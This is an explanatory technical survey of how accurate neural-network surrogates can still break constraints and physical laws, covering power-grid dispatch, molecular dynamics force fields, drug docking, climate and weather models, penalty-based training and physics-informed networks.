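Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, found a more fundamental barrier. They study how to reconstruct a signal x from fewer measurements than x has entries, as medical scanners do. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where A is a known matrix and e is noise. A standard approach, sparse regularisation, looks for a signal that fits the measurements and keeps the sum of its entries' absolute values small, which favours signals with many zeros. For any finite set of measurement vectors y, there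 is a network that outputs an exact solution to this optimisation problem for every y in the set.

An algorithm may still be unable to compute that network. For any whole number K greater than 2 and any number L of training samples, Colbrook and colleagues construct a class of problems in which all of the following are true:

- No algorithm can produce a network with K correct digits. Even a randomised algorithm can't do so with a probability above one half.
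- An algorithm can produce a network with K − 1 correct digits, but no fixed number of training samples is always enough.
- An algorithm can produce a network with K − 2 correct digits from only L training samples.

The theorem assumes that algorithms receive approximations of the matrix and the measurements. These can be as precise as the algorithm requests but are never exact, just as a computer can store √2 to any number of digits but not completely. The relevant condition numbers, which measure sensitivity to small changes, are at most 1, so the difficulty doesn't come from ill-conditioning.

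A variation on the two-generator example shows how more precise data can fail to help. Suppose demand is 100 MW and an algorithm reads the cost of power from each generator digit by digit. If A is even slightly cheaper, the only cheapest schedule is (100, 0). If B is cheaper, it is (0, 100), and if the costs are equal, any split is optimal. The algorithm has to stop reading at some point, and if the digits agree up to then, later ones could still make either generator cheaper. Whatever schedule it outputs is therefore at least 50 MW away from the cheapest in one of these cases. That schedule may still meet demand, stay within both generators' limits and cost almost nothing extra. Failing to approximate one particular solution is therefore not always a safety problem, although in a medical image it could mean a missing or invented detail.

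Colbrook and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 samples from such classes, using signals with 20 entries and 19 measurements. For K = 3, one type of network had an error of 0.0030 and another had an error of 0.0026, so neither got its error down to 0.001. Making the approximations of the data about a million times more precise did not change either error.

The barrier does not apply to every reconstruction problem. If clearly different sparse signals always produce clearly different measurements, an algorithm can construct accurate and stable networks, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. Colbrook and colleagues show that suitable random sampling patterns relevant to magnetic resonance imaging satisfy such a condition with high probability.

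*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) reports a similar paradox in classification. For many simple problems, accurate and stable networks exist, but training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture gives results that are either inaccurate or unstable.

### Why training almost never satisfies an equality exactly

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (July 2026) presents a theorem about equality constraints on a network's output, such as a set of probabilities that must sum to one. The theorem requires an analytic activation function, which is one that a power series reproduces exactly near every point. Sigmoid, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) all qualify. The network must also have more parameters than the training data can fix, so that many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. These settings form a set M.

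The proof relies on the identity theorem. If an analytic function on a connected region equals zero on any part of it with positive volume, then it equals zero throughout. The paper applies this twice:

1. Fix the weights and vary the input. The amount by which the probabilities miss a total of one is an analytic function of the input. Either it is zero for every input, or it is non-zero for almost every input. A network can't satisfy the equality on half of the domain and break it on the other half.
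2. Fix one input that is not in the training data and vary the weights within M. The network has enough freedom to fit all the data and also give a wrong total at this new input, so the error there is not zero throughout M. By the identity theorem, it is zero only on a part of M with no volume. Networks that satisfy the equality everywhere all belong to that negligible part.

The same reasoning applies to the balance A + B = d, because A + B − d is also an analytic function of demand. So the constraint can hold at every training point and still fail almost everywhere between them.

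To conclude that training finds a violating network, the paper assumes that gradient descent starts from random weights and converges to M. It then uses a result that, for almost all step sizes, gradient descent has probability zero of reaching a given zero-volume set in any finite number of steps. This does not settle where training ends up in the limit, because M itself has zero volume among all possible weights and training is still assumed to converge to it. To extend the result to the limit, the paper relies on a standard framework from the study of saddle points and gives no detailed proof, so its claim about M is better supported than its claim about training.

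The proof also needs M to be connected for its second use of the identity theorem, and researchers have constructed datasets where M is not connected. It excludes ReLU networks, because a piecewise linear function can be zero on a whole region without being zero everywhere. The two-unit network for the generators even satisfies A + B = d at every demand from 50 to 180 MW. The theorem also doesn't cover inequalities or rules that compare outputs for different inputs, such as monotonicity.

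The theorem concerns only exact satisfaction and gives no lower bound on the size of the violation. An engineer with a tolerance of 0.1 MW needs to know how large the violations become.

### Average and worst case in power grids

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) were the first to measure this over the whole input domain of neural networks that schedule generators. They used DC optimal power flow, a simplified dispatch problem in which line flows depend linearly on generation and demand. Their grids had from 9 to 300 buses, and each load could vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum.

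For each grid, the researchers solved 100,000 cases and used 80% for training and the rest for testing. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units to minimise the mean squared error, with no penalty for constraint violations. The networks predicted the output of every generator except the balancing generator, which made up the difference between supply and demand. The researchers then searched for the worst input by solving an optimisation problem with whole-number variables exactly. They repeated this for five networks per grid and averaged the results.

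The table shows the mean error as a percentage of each generator's range. "Average" is the largest violation in each test case, averaged over all test cases. "Worst in data" covers all 100,000 cases, and "proved worst" covers every permitted combination of loads. Violations are in megawatts.

| Grid | Mean error | Generators: average | Generators: worst in data | Generators: proved worst | Lines: average | Lines: worst in data | Lines: proved worst |
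|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.07% | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 1.02 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 0.01% | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 buses | 0.31% | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 0.90% | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 96.13 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-bus grid, a model with a mean error of 0.31% could still produce a generator overload of 997.8 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. That is about 120 times the average violation and nearly seven times the worst in 100,000 cases. For the lines, the worst proved violation was 33 times the worst in the data, so testing on a large random sample would have greatly underestimated how badly the model could violate the limits.

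Venzke and colleagues also calculated the uniform error, defined as the largest distance between a predicted and an optimal generator setting. On the 118-bus grid, it was 266% of the generator's range, while the largest error in the data was 35%. For the 300-bus grid, the solver could not finish this calculation within three hours.

The cost and the limits are linear, so the cheapest schedule is a piecewise linear function of the loads, and some ReLU network can represent it exactly. These failures therefore can't be due to a limit on what ReLU networks in general can represent. But an exact network may need more than 150 hidden units, and the experiment does not separate the effects of network size, limited data and imperfect training.

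Errors often accumulated at the balancing generator. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 trained networks. In 24 of the 35, the worst line violation was on a line connected directly to its bus.

On the 57-bus grid, the calculation proved that no permitted combination of loads could overload a line, although the generators could exceed their limits by 23.7 MW. A trained network can therefore satisfy some constraints for every permitted input without being specially designed to.

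The way the training data were sampled may partly explain why the worst cases were at the edge of the input domain. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads. If they were all the same size and varied independently, about 99% of random samples would have a total demand between 77% and 83% of the maximum, and a sample with nearly every load at its maximum would practically never occur. But in a real grid, loads often rise together, for instance when people turn on air conditioning during a heatwave.

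Training a network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use may improve its worst-case figures. Venzke and colleagues took networks trained on loads from 60% to 100% and calculated their worst cases over narrower ranges. For loads between 68% and 92%, all the worst-case figures for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids were less than a fifth of those for the full range.

A designer who needs the full range up to 100% would have to train on loads above 100%. The dispatch problem often has no solution at those loads, which is why Venzke and colleagues stopped at 100%. A wider training range is therefore hardest to obtain at peak demand, when the grid has the least room for error.

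## Where have accurate scientific models broken physical laws?

The limits in a power grid come from its equipment. In chemistry and atmospheric science, surrogates replace calculations that obey laws of nature, such as conservation of energy. An accurate surrogate can break these laws too. Researchers have measured such violations in simulations of moving atoms, predictions of how drug molecules attach to proteins, and models of weather and climate.

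### Forces that create energy

A molecular dynamics simulation tracks the motion of atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). At each step, it computes the force on every atom and updates the atoms' velocities and positions. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take too long for large systems, so researchers train surrogates on their results. Even a nanosecond of simulated time requires about a million steps, so the surrogate has to be fast as well as accurate.

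Many of these surrogates output a single number, the potential energy V of the whole arrangement of atoms. The force on atom j then follows from how steeply the energy falls as that atom moves:

fⱼ = −∂V/∂rⱼ,

where rⱼ is the atom's position. A direct-force model skips the derivative and outputs the forces themselves. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, calculating the derivative costs two to three times as much as evaluating learned forces. Direct-force models sometimes also report lower errors, plausibly because they can fit the forces without keeping them consistent with an energy.

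However, a model that predicts forces directly, without taking the derivative of an energy, is not guaranteed to conserve energy. When atoms move, the forces do work on them, equal to force times distance added up along the path. If the forces come from an energy V, the work along any path equals the drop in V between its two ends, so the work around a closed path is zero. Conversely, if the work around every closed path is zero, the forces must come from some energy. A direct-force model usually has no such energy, so its atoms can return to their starting positions with more speed than they had at first.

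Suppose a spring of stiffness k holds an atom near the centre of a plane. The true force at position (x, y) is (−kx, −ky), and a model adds a small swirl to it:

F(x, y) = (−kx − εy, −ky + εx).

At distance R from the centre, the model's error is εR, a fraction ε/k of the true force. The swirl always pushes anticlockwise. When the atom goes once around a circle of radius R in that direction, the spring does no work and the swirl adds energy εR × 2πR = 2πεR². The atom's total energy on this circle is about kR², so each turn increases it by a fraction 2πε/k. With a force error of 0.4%, the energy grows by 2.5% per turn and doubles after about 28 turns. A smaller ε slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

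*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) gives the general test for a smooth force field. For every pair of coordinates a and b, the derivatives must be symmetric:

∂Fₐ/∂R_b = ∂F_b/∂Rₐ.

In the spring example, moving the atom along y changes the force along x by −ε per unit of distance, while moving it along x changes the force along y by +ε. The symmetry test compares these two slopes, and a small uniform error in the forces does not ensure that the slopes are accurate. A designer can build the symmetry into a direct-force model, but training a model to match forces does not guarantee it.

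Ordinary error measures can fail to show that a model breaks a physical law. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) constructs two models of a pair of atoms. Model A's energy is slightly wrong, and its forces are the exact derivative of that wrong energy. Model B has exactly the right energy but uses A's forces. Both have the same force error and B has no energy error, so B would rank first on accuracy. But on a test of whether a model's forces match its own energy, A scores 1.00 and B only 0.43. In a simulation, the total energy computed from B would rise and fall as the atoms vibrate.

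### Runaway heating in simulated water

In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) trained two versions of one network on quantum-mechanical calculations of liquid water. The mean force error was 19.4 meV/Å (thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström) for the version that derived its forces from an energy and 24.8 meV/Å for the version that predicted them directly. Both errors are less than 1% of the typical force within a water molecule, about 3,900 meV/Å.

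To measure how far a model is from conserving energy, the researchers divided the size of the antisymmetric part of its force derivatives by the size of the full set of derivatives. This ratio is zero for a conservative model, whose forces come from an energy, and close to ε/k in the spring example. It was 0.004 for the direct water model and 0.015 for Orb-v2, a general-purpose direct-force model. But for atoms about 6 Å apart, the antisymmetric part was comparable in size to the derivatives. The relative error is therefore largest for the slow, collective motions of many molecules.

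The researchers also moved one water molecule around a closed path, rotating and deforming it while the other molecules stayed fixed. The conservative models did no net work beyond rounding error. The direct water model added 132 meV and Orb-v2 added 15 meV.

In a simulation of isolated water, the total energy should stay constant. With the conservative model, the temperature fluctuated around its starting value. The direct water model heated the water by about 7 degrees per picosecond (10⁻¹² seconds). At that rate, water at room temperature would pass its normal boiling point in about 10 picoseconds. Orb-v2 heated it ten times faster, though it was at a disadvantage because it was not trained on this dataset. But it had added much less energy on the closed path, so a single path is a poor guide to what happens in a simulation.

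Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature steady. It can remove the extra heat, but it has side effects. The table shows how far the average temperature was from the target of 300 kelvin, first for all atoms and then for hydrogen and oxygen separately. A local thermostat acts on each atom independently, while a global one rescales all velocities together. A shorter response time means a stronger thermostat.

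| Thermostat | Response time | Direct water model: all / H / O | Orb-v2: all / H / O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1,000 fs | +12.8 / +11.2 / +16.2 | +51.0 / +60.4 / +33 |
| Local | 100 fs | +1.4 / +1.3 / +1.6 | +4.2 / +5.9 / +0.9 |
| Local | 10 fs | +0.1 / 0.0 / +0.2 | +0.4 / +0.6 / +0.1 |
| Global | 10 fs | +0.3 / −4.4 / +9.9 | +1.0 / +36.2 / −70 |

The strongest local thermostat gives the right temperature but slows the diffusion of the molecules by a factor of about five. The simulation must then run much longer to explore the same range of arrangements, which takes more time than direct forces save. The global thermostat hardly disturbs the motion and keeps the average temperature nearly right. But with Orb-v2, the hydrogen atoms are 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, whereas in equilibrium both should have the same temperature.

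Direct forces also cause problems in geometry optimisation, which looks for a stable structure by moving atoms along the forces until the forces vanish. If the forces are not the gradient of any energy, the atoms can follow a loop forever. Under strict convergence criteria, the direct model Orb-v2 succeeded for 9% of liquid water structures, compared with 83% for MACE, a general-purpose conservative model. The more accurate direct water model succeeded for 52%, close to the 58% of its conservative counterpart. Accuracy therefore helps much more in geometry optimisation than in a long simulation.

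Even a conservative model conserves only the energy it has learned, which differs slightly from the true energy. *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) points out that the true energy can therefore change during a simulation. But if the learned potential energy is never off by more than ε, this change can't exceed 2ε, however long the simulation runs, because kinetic energy plus learned potential energy stays constant. A bound on the force error of a direct-force model gives no such limit, because the error can keep doing work as the path gets longer.

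### Keeping most of the speed

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti recommend combining the two kinds of force. Their scheme moves the atoms with the cheap direct forces at every step. Every M steps, it also calculates the conservative forces and corrects the velocities by M times the difference between the two. If a conservative force takes F times as long to calculate as a direct one, the average cost per step is in theory

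1 + (F − 1)/M

times that of direct forces alone. For F = 2 and M = 8, this is 1.125. In the water simulation, the mixed scheme with M = 8 took 1.18 times as long as direct forces, compared with 1.92 times for conservative forces at every step. The results were essentially indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation.

Predicting forces directly can also shorten training. The researchers first trained a network to predict energies and forces separately, then fine-tuned its energy output so that the derivative gave the right forces. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained from the start to derive forces from energy, and it took about a third of the training time.

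Gouraud, Cattin and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping*, calculate the direct forces with a separate network of about 287,000 parameters that imitates a conservative model with 9.5 million. By design, the small network's forces add up to zero across all the atoms and rotate with the molecule. For large boxes of water, the mixed scheme ran more than four times as fast as the large model alone. With MACE-OFF23, a slower conservative model, it ran 3.7 to 5.6 times as fast on water and proteins.

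Much of this gain comes from the small network's size. For two proteins in water, the scheme was about 30% faster than a version whose small network was conservative, and about 15% faster once the researchers fine-tuned that network for each protein. The scheme remained accurate, and its calculated energies of dissolving 44 small molecules in water differed from the large model's results by an average of 0.11 kcal/mol.

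The scheme introduces a rare failure. If the two networks' predictions differ greatly for some arrangement of atoms, the correction applies a very large force, and a simulation that has run normally for a long time can suddenly break down. The program monitors this difference, and when it exceeds a threshold, the program returns to the last saved state and uses only the large model for a few picoseconds. At the longest stable time step, this happened about once every 10 nanoseconds.

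Other methods avoid predicting forces directly. *Implicit Machine Learning Force Fields Accelerate Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2026) reports faster simulations that still conserve energy, and argues that direct-force methods suit only short simulations.

### Can more data teach a model to conserve energy?

The true forces are conservative, so a direct-force model with no error would be conservative too. Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti therefore expect some of the problems to become less severe as models and datasets grow.

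Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Orb-v3*. They released both direct and conservative successors to Orb-v2 and tested how well each predicts the thermal conductivity of crystals. The calculation depends on second and third derivatives of the energy, so it is sensitive to errors in the slopes of the forces. The Orb-v3 models below were trained on about 55 million structures from the OMat24 dataset. The neighbour limit is the maximum number of surrounding atoms a model includes for each atom, and speed is in steps per second for 1,000 atoms.

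| Model | Neighbour limit | Forces | Conductivity error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orb-v2 | 20 | Direct | 1.732 | 88.3 |
| Orb-v3 | 20 | Direct | 0.472 | 216.5 |
| Orb-v3 | 20 | Conservative | 0.413 | 41.2 |
| Orb-v3 | None | Direct | 0.575 | 125.0 |
| Orb-v3 | None | Conservative | 0.216 | 28.1 |

The direct version improved greatly without any built-in constraint. It nearly matches the conservative version at five times the speed with the neighbour limit, but its error is more than twice as large without it. The new models differ from Orb-v2 in design, so more data may not explain the whole improvement.

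On an older, smaller dataset, the direct Orb-v3 models overfitted to the forces and modelled the higher derivatives poorly. Rhodes and colleagues solved this by training them on the predictions of a conservative Orb-v3 model instead of the original data, so the direct models learned their good behaviour partly from a model with the constraint built in.

Rhodes and colleagues conclude that conservation is not strictly required for a general-purpose model. The conductivity test supports this for properties that depend on small displacements around a stable structure, but it does not measure how energy slowly builds up over a long simulation. Rhodes and colleagues also acknowledge that the right choice may depend on the task.

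Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled up further, to a model with 730 million parameters, in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*. They found that direct-force models often did worse on physical properties than conservative models with equal or higher test errors. When they relaxed about 257,000 crystal structures, 70% kept their original symmetry to within 0.01 Å with conservative forces, but only 16% with direct forces. At a looser tolerance of 0.1 Å, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most deviations were small. They recommend using direct forces for the first stage of training or in combination with conservative forces.

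The same models were much better at learning that a structure's energy should not change when the whole structure rotates. Although this rule is not built into these networks, the conservative version matched the best models that do have it built in, at least when the researchers averaged its predictions over a set of rotations. Networks can learn the rule by training on rotated copies of each structure, and Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 orientations would cover the possibilities. They know of no equally simple way to teach energy conservation. For 30 atoms, energy conservation requires 4,005 pairs of force derivatives to match in every arrangement, and calculating these derivatives during training takes too much computation.

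### Molecules in the right place with the wrong shape

Docking programs predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square distance (RMSD) between the predicted positions of the molecule's non-hydrogen atoms and their positions in an experimental crystal structure. By convention, a prediction within 2 Å counts as correct.

Because the RMSD averages over atoms, it can hide a serious error in one place. If one atom in a 25-atom molecule is 1 Å out of place and the others are exact, the RMSD is √(1/25) = 0.2 Å, far below the threshold. But a carbon–carbon single bond is only about 1.5 Å long, so this error could stretch it by two thirds.

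Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, wrote a program that checks predictions for errors of this kind:

- **Chemistry:** The molecule must have the right atoms and bonds and the right chirality. (A chiral molecule differs from its mirror image, as a left hand differs from a right hand.)
- **Shape:** Bond lengths and angles may be at most 25% outside their normal range. Aromatic rings must be flat to within 0.25 Å, and atoms that share no bond must not be too close together. The molecule's energy may be at most 100 times the average for a set of 50 computer-generated shapes.
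- **Fit:** The molecule must not clash with the protein. For example, less than 7.5% of its volume may overlap with the protein's.

These limits are generous. Nearly all the experimental structures in the researchers' test sets passed, but many neural network predictions failed. The table shows results for 85 well-known protein–drug complexes.

| Method | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and valid |
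|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Neural network | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Neural network | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Neural network | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock appears to be the best method when judged on RMSD alone, but two classical programs do better when the predictions must also be physically valid. The classical programs include physical knowledge in their search. For instance, they let the drug molecule turn only around bonds that can rotate, and they penalise clashes with the protein. Some of the networks lacked such safeguards. TankBind often got the chirality wrong, Uni-Mol often predicted impossible bond lengths, and EquiBind tended to place the molecule where it clashed with the protein.

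The networks had trained on many of these 85 complexes. On 308 newer ones, Gold and AutoDock Vina produced physically valid predictions within 2 Å for 55% and 58%, while DiffDock, the best of the networks, did so for only 12%. Besides making physically invalid predictions, the networks struggled to place molecules in unfamiliar proteins.

Buttenschoen and colleagues then repaired the predictions with a force field, a set of formulas for the energy of bonds, angles and contacts. They held the protein still and moved the drug molecule's atoms until its energy stopped falling. The repair made many more of the predictions from DiffDock, DeepDock, TankBind and Uni-Mol valid, and sometimes made them more accurate. In one Uni-Mol prediction, it flattened the rings, shortened an overlong bond and reduced the RMSD from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. DiffDock still did worse than the classical programs after this step.

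These scores apply to methods published between 2021 and early 2023, not to later systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the structure of the protein and the small molecule together.

### Closing the budgets of a climate model

Global climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to show individual clouds. In *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (2019), Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues trained networks to supply the effects of these clouds. From 304 numbers that describe a column, a network predicts more than 200 others, including how fast clouds and convection heat and moisten each level. The outputs must satisfy conservation laws for energy, water, long-wave radiation and short-wave radiation. For example, the water a column gains must equal evaporation minus precipitation.

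The training data consisted of 42 million samples from a simulation. The table gives the mean squared error and the mean squared violation of the four laws, both in (W/m²)².

| Model | Error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Unconstrained network | 149 | 90 |
| Network with a small penalty for violations | 151 | 38 |
| Network with the laws built in | 152 | 0.00000000085 |

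The unconstrained network has about half the error of linear regression, but its violation of physical laws is more than three times as large. This is possible because large errors can cancel while small ones add up. Beucler and colleagues warn that in a long climate simulation, the energy such a model creates could exceed the warming effect of greenhouse gases.

Building the conservation laws into the network removed almost all of the violation and increased the error by only about 2%. The network predicts all but four of the outputs, and four fixed steps calculate the rest from the conservation laws, in the same way that generator B's output is calculated as d − A. In the standard version, the last two steps set the moistening and heating of the lowest level.

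Errors tend to concentrate in the outputs that balance the budget, as they do in the generator that balances a grid. Giving these outputs more weight in training reduced the problem but lowered overall accuracy somewhat. Including the four steps during training also helped, because the network could learn from the errors they produced. Adding the steps only after training changed the total error by less than 3%, but in one case it raised the mean squared error of a calculated output from 44 to 240.

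The network with the laws built in was the most accurate for the combined heating and moistening term in the energy budget, but it was not more accurate for precipitation or for every part of that term. Beucler and colleagues note that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good predictions far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

### Conservation in weather forecasts

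Weather models such as FuXi predict the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead and then use their own output as the next input. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, trained FuXi with and without a set of corrections. Both versions learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. After each six-hour step, the corrections do the following in order:

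1. Set negative amounts of water and precipitation to zero.
2. Adjust the water content of the lower atmosphere so that the total mass of dry air stays the same as at the start.
3. Adjust precipitation so that the global water budget balances.
4. Adjust the air temperature so that the global energy budget balances.

Steps 2 to 4 each multiply a variable by the same factor everywhere the step applies. They balance only global totals, so water could still disappear in one region and appear in another.

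Without the corrections, the imbalance in the global energy budget was on the order of 10¹⁶ watts, or about 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The corrections reduced it to around 10⁹ watts. They also cut the error in the mass of dry air by 80–95%, but limited numerical precision prevented them from removing it entirely. With the corrections, each pass through the training data took about 60 minutes instead of 50 in the main stage.

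The forecasts also improved, typically from the fourth day onwards, and the advantage tended to grow with time. Precipitation forecasts improved most. The uncorrected model predicted persistent drizzle in places that are normally dry, such as the South Pole, and the corrected model avoided this. Its precipitation forecasts were slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based system for the first three days and about 5–7% better after that. The corrections reduced the error in the flows of heat and radiation into and out of the atmosphere by only 0.3–0.5%. Differences that small could be due to chance, because each version was trained only once.

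ERA5 does not conserve mass and energy exactly. The uncorrected model's violations stayed at roughly the same level as ERA5's throughout the 15-day forecasts. The argument that a close approximation must have small violations assumes that the target obeys the law, which ERA5 does not. A network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also reproduce its imbalances, so a larger model or more data of the same kind could not remove them.

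## Does penalising violations during training close the gap?

A network trained only to match data has no separate incentive to respect a limit. The simplest remedy is a soft constraint, with a penalty that grows as an output moves further past the limit. For the two generators, the loss at each training input could be

(A − A*)² + (B − B*)² + w[max(0, A − 100)² + (A + B − d)²],

where A* and B* are the solver's schedule and w is the penalty weight. The full version has similar terms for the other limits.

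If the solver's schedules satisfy the constraints, a network that fits them perfectly has zero error and zero penalty. The two goals conflict if the network can't fit the data perfectly, or if the data violate the constraints, as ERA5 does. The result then depends on the form and weight of the penalty.

### How large must the weight be?

Suppose the data call for an output of y = 2, but the limit is y ≤ 1. With a squared penalty, training minimises

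(y − 2)² + w max(0, y − 1)².

Above the limit, the slope of this loss is 2(y − 2) + 2w(y − 1). Setting it to zero gives y = 1 + 1/(1 + w), so the output exceeds the limit by 1/(1 + w). The violation is 0.1 for w = 9 and 0.01 for w = 99, and no finite weight removes it. A squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit, so its slope there is too small to offset the slope of the data-fitting term.

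An absolute-value penalty, w max(0, y − 1), has slope w as soon as y passes 1. The minimum is at y = 2 − w/2 for weights below 2 and at the limit for any weight of 2 or more. This is called an exact penalty. The threshold of 2 is the rate at which the squared error falls as y increases through the limit, and in a real problem the designer doesn't know it in advance.

### Weights that rise while violations persist

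The Lagrangian method finds the weight during training. It minimises (y − 2)² + λ(y − 1) over y and repeatedly updates the weight λ, called a multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(y − 1)).

The multiplier λ rises while y is above the limit and falls while y is below it. The step size η sets how fast it changes. If λ starts at 0, η is 1 and y is re-optimised after every update, y goes from 2 to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The violation halves each time, and λ approaches 2, the threshold for the exact penalty. In practice, a network usually takes only one training step between updates.

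Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should prefer such methods to fixed weights when a requirement is non-negotiable. They criticise the common practice of adding a fixed multiple of the constrained quantity itself to the loss, because this keeps rewarding lower values after the limit is met. In one of their examples, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. Of 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the same 20 values as step sizes, the Lagrangian method reached 70% in 15 cases. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt takes a full training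 run.

For some problems, no fixed weight of this kind works. Suppose the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. But for any penalty weight c ≥ 0, the graph of cos x + c sin x bends downwards over the whole interval, so its minimum is always at one end, where sin x is either 0 or 1. The Lagrangian method finds π/6 if the multiplier updates are damped to prevent oscillation.

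### When an exact penalty still fails

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism. In the cosine problem, the loss cos x + w max(0, sin x − 0.5) has its lowest point at π/6 once w exceeds about 1.73, but training may still miss it. With w = 10, gradient descent from x = 1.5 moves away from π/6 and stops at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Every small step back from π/2 increases the loss, although a large one would reduce it.

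Training also evaluates the penalty only at sampled inputs, so the network with the 20 MW spike between samples has a penalty of zero for any w.

A penalty does make it easier to check more inputs. Calculating max(0, A − 100) doesn't require the solver's answer, so a designer can add thousands of unsolved cases to the training set. Adding the half-megawatt demands would expose this spike, but not a narrower one between the new samples.

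### Networks trained to satisfy an equation

Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) rely on penalties even more heavily, because they can learn the solution of a differential equation without any solved examples. According to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022), Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the approach, and Raissi and colleagues later named it.

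Consider a wave that moves at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, with u = sin x at time 0.

The solution is sin(x − βt). A PINN takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û of u. If û doesn't satisfy the equation, the left side is not zero, and its value is called the residual. The training loss is

mean of (û − sin x)² at time 0 + λ × mean of (∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)² at sampled points,

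plus a term for the boundaries.

*Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks* (Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues, 2021) found that penalising violations during training works for slow waves but fails for faster ones. At a wave speed of β = 30, the relative error was 90%. Changing the penalty weight λ altered the error but did not solve the problem.

The network was large enough to represent the solution. When the researchers trained the same network first on slow waves and then on gradually faster ones, its error at β = 30 fell to 2%. For an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, training on one short time interval after another reduced the error from 93.5% to 2.4%. They concluded that the penalty makes the loss hard to minimise, because the penalty contains derivatives and can respond very unevenly to changes in the weights.

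### A small residual with a large error

A solution can be inaccurate even when its residual has been minimised. Suppose the sampled times are 0.01 apart. A smooth function could follow the true wave for an instant, fade to zero before the next sampled time and stay there. The zero function also satisfies the wave equation, so the residual is zero at every sample, but the error is close to 100%.

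More samples would expose this function, but for some equations even a small residual over the whole domain does not guarantee an accurate solution. In *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) study Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations, which describe the lowest achievable cost of controlling a system from each state. They construct one with n state variables and measure the residual in the Lᵖ norm. For any p up to n/4, a function can meet the final condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small residual, yet be arbitrarily far from the solution. The usual squared residual has p = 2, so the theorem applies to it when there are eight or more state variables.

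Adding the ripple to an accurate function had the opposite effect, making the residual large while the error stayed small. For these equations, neither a small average residual nor a small error guarantees the other.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, for many of these equations, a small residual does guarantee a small error if p is large enough. The required p grows in proportion to n, so they train on the largest residual instead of the average. At each step, their algorithm searches for the points where the network violates the equation most and adjusts the weights to reduce those violations. The search is not guaranteed to find the worst point, but in their experiments the method gave much more accurate solutions than several others.

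### What newer training methods have changed

Many of the early failures no longer occur with better optimisers and more precise arithmetic. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced several to rounding. PINN training often uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from recent steps. A standard implementation stops when changes fall below 10⁻⁷, but single-precision numbers near 1 are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. Training can therefore stop while slow progress is still possible.

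With double precision, the error for a wave with β = 50 fell from 69% to 0.6%. The researchers also took a network that had stopped at a wrong solution and continued training it in double precision. Its loss fell only slightly but its error dropped steeply, so a designer who watches only the loss can easily conclude that training is finished when the solution is still wrong. The result also suggests that the network had not been trapped in a separate minimum, contrary to what Krishnapriyan and colleagues had thought.

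von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*, tested more recent methods on nine equations. They began with SOAP, an optimiser that rescales the steps for each layer, and then switched to a quasi-Newton method, which builds a detailed estimate of the curvature. The second stage reduced the error by a factor of up to 17,000. Final relative errors ranged from about 10⁻⁸ for the heat equation to just under 1% for a heavy fluid sinking through a lighter one.

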